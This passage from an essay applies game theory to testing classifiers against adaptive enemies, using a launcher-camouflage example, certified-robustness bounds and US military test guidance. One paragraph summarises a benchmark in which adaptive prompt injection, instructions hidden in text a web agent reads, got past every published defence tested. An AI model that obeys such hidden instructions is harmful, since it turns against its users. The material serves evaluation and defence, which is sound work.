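Ehrenberg and colleagues' main method lists possible goals without weighing them. Roussillon and Loiseau do weigh them, in what is called a Bayesian game. An attacker has a type i, which it knows and the defender doesn't, although both know the probability pᵢ of each type. If an attacker of type i uses behaviour v,

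- it gains Uᵢᵘ(v) if the defender misses it
- it loses Uᵢᵈ(v) if the defender detects it.

The defender's payoff is the opposite of the enemy's, minus a penalty for false alarms. At equilibrium, each enemy type gets the highest payoff it can, and the defender gets the highest average payoff it can across the types.

Like Yasodharan and Loiseau's game, this one has a zero-sum equivalent, so the defender's equilibrium strategy also maximises the average payoff the defender can guarantee. The guarantee holds even if some type of attacker behaves unexpectedly, provided the probabilities of the types are right. The types differ in how much they gain from each behaviour, but the game assumes that every type's gain is the defender's loss. An enemy who wants missiles spent on worn-out launchers doesn't fit that assumption.

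The launcher example can include a simple version of such an enemy. Suppose the fielder still counts only misses, and thinks there is a probability s that the enemy wants its launchers seen, perhaps to deter an attack. Otherwise the enemy wants them hidden and knows the odds of the fielder's draw. If the fielder draws Model A with probability p, its expected miss rate in per cent is

s × (6 − 4p) + (1 − s) × max(15 + 35p, 40 − 30p).

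Without the first kind of enemy, the best choice was p = 5/13. Raising p above that saves 4s points per unit of p on the launchers in the open but adds 35(1 − s) on those under netting. This is worthwhile only if 4s exceeds 35(1 − s), so s must be above 35/39, or about 90%.

So a fielder that is 50% or even 85% sure that the enemy wants to be seen should use the same odds as before, although being 50% sure lowers its forecast miss rate from 28.5% to 16.5%. Above 90%, it should switch entirely to Model A, which will miss 2% of the launchers if the fielder is right about the enemy and 50% if it is wrong.

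### One adversarial risk analysis calculation

A Bayesian game still assumes that both sides agree on the probabilities of the types. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security, where each side tries to conceal such information. They prefer adversarial risk analysis, in which the fielder treats the enemy's choice as an uncertain event, forecasts it by considering the decision from the enemy's position, and then picks its own best action. The fielder doesn't have to assume anything about what the two sides jointly know.

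Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues apply this to a classifier that sees an object x′ and must decide whether it is malicious (+) or innocent (−). When both kinds of error are equally bad, their rule is to label it malicious if

P(+) × Σ P(x|+) P(x → x′) > P(−) P(x′|−).

This is the sum from Dalvi and colleagues' adapted filter, except that P(x → x′), the chance that the enemy would turn x into x′, is now the fielder's estimate. It can be anything from 0 to 1, whereas the adapted filter allowed only 0 or 1.

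As an invented example, suppose a drone photographs a vehicle that looks like a lorry under a tarpaulin. One vehicle in five is a launcher. Ten percent of lorries look like this. A launcher looks like this only if its crew disguises it, and half of all launchers could be disguised this way. The fielder needs the probability that the enemy would disguise a launcher when it could.

1. The fielder writes down the enemy's choice. A launcher that survives the day is worth 10 to the enemy, and firing it that day is worth g. A disguised launcher can't fire, and the fielder destroys any launcher that does. If the enemy thinks the disguise will work with probability q, hiding is worth 10q, so the enemy hides the launcher when 10q is greater than g.
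2. The fielder describes what it doesn't know. It has no idea how badly the enemy wants to fire, so it treats every g from 0 to 10 as equally likely. It thinks q lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, again with every value equally likely.
3. A computer draws a value for g and one for q, notes which choice is better for the enemy, and repeats this 1,000 times. The enemy hides the launcher in about 600 of the draws, so P(x → x′) is about 0.6.
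4. The fielder compares the two explanations. Disguised launchers make up 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6% of all vehicles, and lorries with this appearance make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The vehicle is a launcher with probability 6/14, or 43%, and the fielder labels it harmless.

A fielder who treated the average values as certain would reach the opposite answer. With g = 5 and q = 0.6, hiding is worth 6 to the enemy and firing is worth 5, so the enemy always hides. Disguised launchers would then make up 10% of vehicles and the lorries 8%, so the fielder would label the vehicle a launcher.

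The weak point is q, because it depends on what the enemy expects the fielder to do. If the enemy works out that the fielder passes these vehicles, q becomes 1. The enemy then disguises every launcher it can, and half of all launchers get through. If the fielder flags all these vehicles and the enemy knows it, the enemy doesn't use the disguise, and every one the fielder flags is a lorry. In equilibrium, the fielder would flag one in five. The enemy would then put q at 0.8 and hide launchers just often enough to make the two explanations equally likely.

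Rios Insua and colleagues accept that this leads to a chain of questions about what the enemy thinks the fielder thinks. They advise following the chain as far as the fielder has information, then using a deliberately vague distribution. That seems sensible when the enemy can't observe the classifier's decisions, but a fixed answer is risky once the enemy can observe them.

The one-word spam test gives some idea of the benefit. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 19% of spam before the attack and 50% after it. The filter by Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues assumed that the spammer gained about 5 from a message that got through, lost about 5 from one that didn't, and lost between 0.4 and 0.6 by adding the extra word. Its overall accuracy stayed above 90%, but the simulated spammer's true values were exactly the averages that the filter assumed.

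### When the enemy makes mistakes

The tarpaulin calculation allows the fielder to be wrong about the enemy, but its enemy still picks whatever is best by its own lights. Real crews get tired, misread orders and copy what worked last month. A common way to represent this is the logit quantal response, in which the enemy chooses tactic j with probability

σ(j) = exp(λUⱼ) / Σ exp(λUₖ).

Uⱼ is the enemy's payoff from tactic j, and the sum covers all its tactics. At λ = 0 the enemy picks a tactic at random. As λ grows it makes fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that lose the most payoff disappear first.

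In the original launcher example, an enemy's mistakes can't hurt a fielder who plays minimax, because the 5/13 draw keeps the expected miss rate at or below 28.5% against every tactic in the table, including one chosen by mistake. The same limit holds if the fielder misjudges the enemy's goal, though the enemy may want something that the miss rate doesn't measure.

The protection disappears when the two sides' payoffs are no longer opposites. In the earlier case where hiding carried a penalty, the enemy's payoffs against Model B were 6 in the open, −5 under netting and 5 under blankets. An enemy who mistakenly chooses blankets loses only one point, but the fielder misses 40% of the launchers instead of 6%.

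| Enemy's precision | 5/13 draw, hiding is free | Model B, hiding is free | Model B, hiding is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (λ = 0) | 20.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| λ = 0.1 | 27.4% | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| λ = 1 | 28.5% | 40.0% | 15.1% |
| No mistakes | 28.5% | 40% | 6% |

When hiding carries no penalty for the enemy, the miss rate rises as the enemy gets better at choosing. When hiding does carry a penalty, a perfect enemy causes the fewest misses, and an enemy at λ = 0.1 causes slightly more than one who picks at random. The enemy at λ = 0.1 avoids netting, which would be a bad choice, but still can't tell whether using blankets is better than staying in the open.

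Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same pattern in a simulated computer network. The defender places a decoy on one of eight systems at random, with odds the attacker knows, and the attacker picks a system to attack. The payoffs came from published severity scores for real software flaws, and the game isn't zero-sum because the two sides value the systems differently. For each value of λ, the defender knew how error-prone the attacker was and used the best odds against it.

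| Attacker's λ | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −47.34 |
| 0.5 | −51.19 |
| 2 | −49.88 |
| No mistakes | −48.94 |

The defender did worst against an attacker who was only partly rational. In this network the difference from a perfectly rational attacker was small, at 2.25 points, or a little under 5%. The values of λ can't be compared with those in the launcher example because the payoffs are on a different scale.

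Ties between targets caused more trouble than the mistakes did. On a 16-system network with duplicate servers, the usual Stackelberg solution, which breaks ties in the defender's favour, left the attacker indifferent among five targets. An error-prone attacker spread its attacks evenly across all five, so the defender received a payoff of about −77.4 instead of the expected −76.92. With an older version of the severity scores, the defender received about −80 instead of the expected −63 or so.

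The fielder who disliked false alarms from stray blankets would have a similar problem. Raising the chance of Model A to 0.39 gave netting an advantage of only 0.35 points. An enemy with λ = 0.1 would hardly respond to that. It would choose blankets about 49 times for every 51 times it chose netting, and the fielder would get most of the false alarms it had tried to avoid. To steer such an enemy, the fielder has to give netting a large advantage, which means accepting a worse miss rate.

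Rahman and colleagues recommend planning for an error-prone attacker even if the defender doesn't know how error-prone the attacker is. They tried 144 combinations of game, assumed λ and true λ, and this approach beat the Stackelberg solution in all of them. In the 16-system game with the newer scores, however, the gain was at most half a point on a loss of about 77. The improvements of 46% to 175% in the paper's abstract come from a separate set of 25 variants, each with payoffs on its own scale.

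They also tested one fixed strategy, designed for λ = 2, against attackers whose mistakes followed other rules. It did better than the Stackelberg solution against 12 of the 18 attackers. Its clearest losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who usually or always concentrated on a single best target. All the attackers were formulas, so the study doesn't show which kind of mistake human attackers make.

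### Mistakes with a direction

Quantal response treats errors as noise around the right answer. Prospect theory, which psychologists developed from studies of how people choose under risk, predicts errors that lean a particular way. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build three of them into a model of people who alter their features to pass a classifier:

- People feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The standard setting in the paper multiplies losses by 2.25.
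- They judge their prospects from a rough personal reference point, so someone who feels far from the threshold may not try at all.
- They distort probabilities. With a curvature setting of 0.6, the paper's formula turns a 5% chance into about 13% and an 80% chance into about 60%.

A fielder who expects a perfectly rational enemy can make two kinds of mistake. Lv and colleagues call it over-defence when the classifier guards against changes that people don't make, and under-defence when people change more than the classifier allows for.

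If the enemy is loss-averse, the fielder could over-defend in the launcher example. Suppose blankets take 30 points from the enemy's payoff and raise Model B's miss rate by 34 points, from 6% to 40%. A rational enemy would use them. Commanders who weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains would count the 30 points as 67.5 and leave the launchers uncovered, so B would miss only 6%. A fielder who had lowered B's threshold to catch launchers under blankets would have accepted extra false alarms for nothing.

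Lv and colleagues compared classifiers trained for rational behaviour with classifiers trained for biased behaviour on six datasets, including credit records and spam. The classifiers trained for rational behaviour were 5 to 9 points less accurate against biased simulated people than against rational ones. Against biased people, the classifiers trained for biased behaviour were 9 to 13 points more accurate than those trained for rational behaviour. Against rational people, the two kinds differed by at most 3.2 points.

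These tests simulated biased people using the same psychological mechanisms that the training method assumes, which favours the method. A loan applicant is also a poor model for an army's opponent. The familiar figures for loss aversion describe individuals making their own choices, whereas a decision to cover every launcher may involve a staff, a standing order and a supply depot. Lv and colleagues can estimate the biases from pairs of original and altered features, but to do the same, a fielder would need to have seen the same launchers before and after the enemy hid them.

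## Can a test measure the equilibrium error rate?

The launcher example has so far come with its table filled in, but a real tester has to start with an empty one. To fill in a row, the tester needs photographs of launchers hidden in that way, and a large enough random sample will give the miss rate as precisely as needed. To find out which rows belong in the table, the tester has to search for possible disguises, because one that no crew has tried yet won't appear in any sample.

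The simplest case has one fixed model θ, a zero-sum game and an enemy who knows the model. The fielder then wants the worst-case miss rate

W(θ) = max over t in T of m(θ, t),

where T is the set of tactics open to the enemy. Sampling estimates m(θ, t) for a given tactic. To find the maximum, the testers have to do the enemy's job and look for its best response.

### Attacks give a floor and proofs give a ceiling

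Suppose the testers try netting against Model B and it misses 15% of the launchers. Sampling error aside, W(B) is then at least 15%. If they next try blankets and the model misses 40%, the lower bound rises to 40%. Testing more tactics can raise this bound but never lower it, and even if many tactics in a row fail to raise it, the next one might. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every tactic in T. If T has only three tactics, trying all three is enough, but if the enemy can hang any amount of netting at any angle, the testers need a proof.

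Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the same relationship for a network's loss on a single image:

loss under the attack found ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss that the proof allows.

A fielder with several models cares about the value of the game. If the testers can prove that one model, or a random draw between models, misses no more than 45% of launchers whatever the enemy does, the value can't exceed 45%, because the fielder could always use that option. But a lower bound on one model's error rate isn't a lower bound on the value. Model A misses half of the launchers under netting, while the value of the original game is only 28.5%. To show that the value is at least some figure, the testers need a tactic, or a mixture of tactics, against which every available model misses at least that share. Netting alone shows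 only that the value is at least 15%, since model B misses 15% of launchers under netting and model A misses more.

The floor also depends on the game being zero-sum. When blankets cost the enemy 35 units, it left its launchers in the open and Model B missed 6% of them. Testers with a blanket would still have measured a 40% miss rate, which the enemy could have caused but which would have been a poor forecast of the actual rate.

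### How a proof covers attacks nobody has tried

The most developed proofs concern small changes to an image's pixels. A network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Suppose that changing every pixel by up to ε can't change any score by more than L × ε, where L is a known number called the Lipschitz constant. The leading score can then fall by at most Lε and the runner-up can rise by at most Lε, so the label stays the same as long as

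ε < (leading score − runner-up) / 2L.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to have a known L, gives a general version for other ways of measuring the change. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.10, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the label, whoever designs the change. With a lead of 0.05, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.025. A change of 0.03 might still leave the label unchanged, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that.

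This calculation takes one run of the network. Checking a finished network exactly is much harder. Brau and colleagues note that for common designs the problem is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard like the two-level problems described earlier. Faster checkers use approximations, and a loose approximation fails to certify some safe images. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that the share of images certified therefore depends on the checker as well as the network.

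A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a launcher as a lorry, the certificate means only that slight changes to the picture won't change that label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any change within the limit.

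### Why earlier claims of robustness failed

Developers didn't always see the need for proofs, because many defences did well in tests. According to Brau and colleagues, someone would usually propose a defence and show that it worked against known attacks, and then a stronger or just better-tuned attack would weaken it. The original measurements were valid lower bounds on the worst-case error rate, but people had read them as estimates of it.

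The remedy is adaptive evaluation, in which testers design the attack for the specific defence they are testing. The test in which Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter had 93 misses was not adaptive, because the spammer was still attacking the previous filter.

The same thing has happened with language models, where the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two adaptive evaluations of published defences. In one, the attacks got past all 12 defences tested, and in the other, they got past all eight. Many of these defences had looked robust against fixed attacks.

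In its own tests, the non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses one standard attack. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its inputs and decision rules but not the model's internal weights, and can query the defended system for up to ten rounds. The attacker carries nothing over from one page or defence to the next. These limits are reasonable for a benchmark, but the result depends on the search budget, and a real attacker could continue past ten rounds and reuse what worked before.

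A test's result also depends on who searches for the disguise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple automated methods broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than people could. Against language models, people have been more effective, and skilled people still find attacks where automated methods fail. I don't know of any comparable evidence about netting and blankets. A tester who has tried only software, or only experienced crews, should be slow to conclude that no better disguise exists.

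### How far apart the floor and the ceiling are

Researchers usually compare attacks with proofs on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from earlier sections. In the usual test, the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) gathered results for 98 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attack. Under a standard set of four automated attacks, the networks' average accuracy was 53.4%, and the highest was 75.3%.

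Melis and colleagues measured accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on the same networks. They trained a "teacher" network against attacks, then used it to train a "student" whose behaviour a checker could verify. Their comparison also includes SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant, which had the best certified accuracy of the methods they listed. The table gives these accuracies as error rates.

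| Network | Error without attack | Error under attack (floor) | Error that no proof rules out (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust on RobustBench | 6.4% | 24.7% | not reported |
| Teacher | 26.5% | 58.0% | about 100% |
| Student | 46.3% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| SortNet | 45.2% | not reported | 59.6% |

The student's worst-case error on these images is known to within a percentage point, but the teacher's could be anywhere from 58% to 100%, as far as anyone has proved. The checker couldn't verify the teacher on any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at roughly zero.

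A fielder would choose the teacher over the student by comparing floors, but the student by comparing ceilings. Neither comparison shows which network is better against the best possible attack. SortNet must have a lower worst-case error than the student on this test, because its ceiling of 59.6% is below the student's floor of 63.3%. SortNet's range overlaps the teacher's, so the bounds don't show which of those two is better.

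The best error rate measured by attack and the best one proved are 35 points apart, though they belong to different networks. For the network at the top of RobustBench, I expect the true error rate to be much closer to 24.7% than to 100%, because researchers widely accept the four attacks as a strong test. But that expectation depends on how well people have searched for attacks so far. RobustBench also runs the same attacks on every network, so an attack designed for this one could still do better.

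Attacks do limit what a proof can achieve. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as the most that even a perfect checker could certify. If attacks leave the student with 36.7% accuracy, no proof can certify more than that. A team can therefore run the attacks first and then decide whether the proof is worth the computing time.

Even a certified figure has a sampling error. The proof covers every permitted change to the 10,000 test photographs, but not other photographs. The student's ceiling would have a margin of about 0.9 points either way for new photographs drawn from the same distribution. The proofs also don't apply to netting, which changes the pixels it covers by far more than 3%. There can be no such ceiling for launchers until somebody describes mathematically everything a crew might do.

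### How many photographs does one tactic need?

Suppose testers cover launchers with thermal blankets, photograph them 100 times and find that Model B misses 40. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. That interval is too wide to separate B's worst case of 40% from A's worst case of 50%, and this difference was the only reason for preferring B. The testers need nearly 400 photographs per model, each showing the tactic that model handles worst, to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference.

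That calculation treats every photograph as an independent trial. In practice the testers might have ten launchers and photograph each of them ten times. If two pictures of the same launcher have a correlation of 0.5, because a badly fitted blanket shows up in both, the 100 pictures carry as much information as

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

independent ones. The interval then runs from about 18% to 63%. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, whose example is also a system for detecting enemy targets, list small samples among the main limits on military testing. They also warn that testers may overlook critical scenarios altogether.

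Good results need a different formula. If a model misses none of 300 launchers under some tactic, its true miss rate isn't necessarily zero. A model that missed 1% of them would get through 300 independent trials without a miss about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

With ten tactics and 300 trials of each, the testers have ten chances to be unlucky. To be 95% sure of all ten bounds together, they can allow each one a 0.5% chance of failing, and the bound rises to

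1 − 0.005^(1/300) ≈ 1.8%.

Pooling all 3,000 trials would give a much tighter bound of 0.1%, but only for an enemy who uses the ten tactics equally often. A real enemy would concentrate on whichever tactic the model handles worst.

For a known list of tactics, even the value of the game is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the testers take 100 independent photographs for each combination of model and tactic and get exactly the miss rates in the launcher table. The errors in the individual miss rates partly cancel, and the estimated value is 28.5%, give or take about 4.3 points. Slightly wrong odds also do little harm. If the testers estimated B's miss rate under blankets at 45% when it was really 40%, the fielder would draw Model A with probability 3/7 instead of 5/13. Its true worst-case miss rate would then be 30%, which is 1.5 points above the lowest it could achieve.

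### The tactic nobody tested

Suppose the enemy also has a fourth tactic that the testers didn't think of. It parks its launchers in open-sided sheds, which break up their outlines and hide much of their heat. Model A misses 60% of these launchers and Model B misses 55%.

The fielder can no longer offset one model's weakness with the other's strength. Its best strategy is to always use Model B, the enemy puts every launcher in a shed, and the value of the game rises from 28.5% to 55%. A fielder who keeps drawing A with probability 5/13, the probability calculated from the test results, misses 56.9% of launchers. More photographs of netting and blankets would have narrowed the interval around 28.5% but not moved it closer to 55%. The bounds in the previous section would not have helped either, because each applies only to the tactics in the test.

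In a zero-sum game, a longer list of tactics can raise the value or leave it alone, but it can't lower it. So the value that testers compute from an incomplete list is a floor for the true one, apart from sampling error. (With costs, a new tactic can lower the miss rate, if the enemy prefers it and the model happens to handle it well.)

Sampling noise biases the answer in the opposite direction. Suppose the model misses exactly 10% of launchers under each of ten tactics, and the testers use 100 photographs per tactic. The measured miss rates will vary by chance, and the highest of the ten will average about 15%. Reporting that figure as the worst case overstates the true rate by half. Testers can remove this upward bias by using the first set of photographs only to choose the worst tactic, then measuring its miss rate on new ones.

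Both errors can occur in the same test. Ten yes-or-no choices, such as netting or no netting and engine on or off, make 1,024 combinations. Suppose the model misses 60% of the launchers under ten of these combinations and 10% under all the others. A team that tests ten combinations at random has only about a 9% chance of including one with the 60% miss rate. Otherwise, it will report a miss rate of about 15%, which is above the true 10% rate for the combinations it tried but far below the 60% rate for the ones the enemy can find.

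The two biases don't cancel, and reducing one doesn't reduce the other. Taking more pictures of each combination would bring the 15% down towards 10%, further from the truth. The team would have to try about 265 randomly chosen combinations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. A search that learns from each result should need fewer, if combinations close to a bad one are also somewhat bad. The team could run most of the search on simulated images and take only the most promising disguises to a test range, though the simulated search can't find a disguise that uses a shed if the simulator leaves out sheds.

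### What US test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to attack the AI-enabled systems they test. Tests of how well a system survives in combat must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion includes the disguises in the launcher example. Poisoning means corrupting the training data, while interrogation and extraction involve querying a system to learn about it or retrieve information from it. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the kind of training that produces most target classifiers.

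For the model itself, the test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of targets found, or 100% minus the miss rate. Testers must also keep an independent set of test cases that the developers never see. This set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data.

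All of this is sensible, but no single set of cases can represent an enemy who responds to the model, as the first comparison of Models A and B showed. The manual notes that threats change quickly, and it requires the strategy to identify measures that testers must repeat after the system enters service. But it does not require a worst-case or equilibrium error rate.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. These would add ceilings on the error rate to the floors that tests provide. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) lists adversarial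 testing among its methods for planning and running tests.

Actual testing lagged behind. In a March 2025 presentation, DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, said that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist", which left important weaknesses unknown. Red-teaming means having a team play the enemy. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), calls for test ranges to have enough movable copies of enemy vehicles, with camouflage and decoys typical of those the enemy uses. Testers could then fill in the rows for disguises already in use, but an enemy who has studied a new classifier may choose a disguise that isn't typical yet.

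The National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force comes closest to addressing the problem of the untested tactic. Its committee found that research on attacks relied on benchmark datasets that were "inadequate for simulating operational attacks", and that defences built for known attacks don't work against novel ones. It also thought that many published attacks were impractical because they need free access to the model, which ordinary security would prevent. But it noted that an attack developed on an accessible model may also work on a protected one.

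The committee's research priorities included red-teaming an enemy who never breaks into the fielder's computers and relies on "camouflage, concealment, and denial". The launcher enemy fits this description. The committee also recommended that the Air Force measure how much ordinary performance it gives up for robustness against both known and novel attacks. Bunzel's results suggest how large that loss could be. On unaltered photographs, the attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

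In the National Academies' study, testers check a system against the threats the red team has found, as far as those threats are detectable. The committee considered it impossible to test every trigger an enemy might have planted in the training data, so it also wanted monitors to check for failures while the system runs. It didn't recommend calculating an equilibrium error rate.

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system for testing AI, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), which quotes the notice, the system must simulate degraded networks and include software that does a red team's job by running hostile prompts and other patterns of attack. The notice also requires benchmarks to have "gaming resistance".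 This presumably means that a company shouldn't be able to get a good score by tuning its model to the test, which has little to do with game theory.

*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) quotes a further requirement that decision makers can easily understand the results and act on them. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that the benchmarks must be able to distinguish different levels of performance. None of the published requirements mentions an equilibrium figure. Running the same library of attack patterns against every model would give comparable lower bounds on their error rates. But a library that never changes is a fixed attack, and earlier defences passed tests against many fixed attacks. The system would come much closer to measuring a best response if the red-teaming software searched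 for new attacks on each model it tested.

### What a report of the figure has to state

The same classifier can have several equilibrium error rates, so a single percentage isn't enough for a decision maker to act on. A report of an equilibrium error rate has to include the following.

- **The fielder's options:** which models it has, how often each raises false alarms, and whether it commits to one or draws at random.
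- **The enemy's options:** every tactic in the calculation, the limits on each, which combinations are possible, and who drew up the list.
- **Knowledge and timing:** what the enemy knows about the model, and how long each side needs to change its choice.
- **Costs:** what each tactic is assumed to cost the enemy, with a range, and the cost at which the enemy would switch to something else.
- **Goals:** what the enemy is trying to achieve, and what happens to the figure if it wants something different.
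- **Conditions:** the vehicles, terrain, weather and sensors that the test cases represent.
- **The search:** who looked for new tactics, how many they tried, how much access to the model they had, and whether they adapted to it.
- **The sampling:** the number of independent trials for each tactic, the interval, any allowance for testing several tactics, and whether the testers measured the worst one again on new cases.
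- **Proof:** which tactics a proof covers, if any.
- **Expiry:** the date of the tests, and what would make them out of date, such as the first photograph of a launcher in a shed.

For Model B, such a report could be short. In a fresh test of thermal blankets, the worst of three tactics, the model missed 40 of 100 launchers when deployed alone against an enemy who knows it. The 95% interval for this miss rate is 30% to 50%. The testers tried no combinations of tactics and have no proof about other disguises, so the worst-case miss rate may be higher. The figure rests on the assumptions that hiding has no drawback for the enemy and that the enemy wants its launchers to go unseen.
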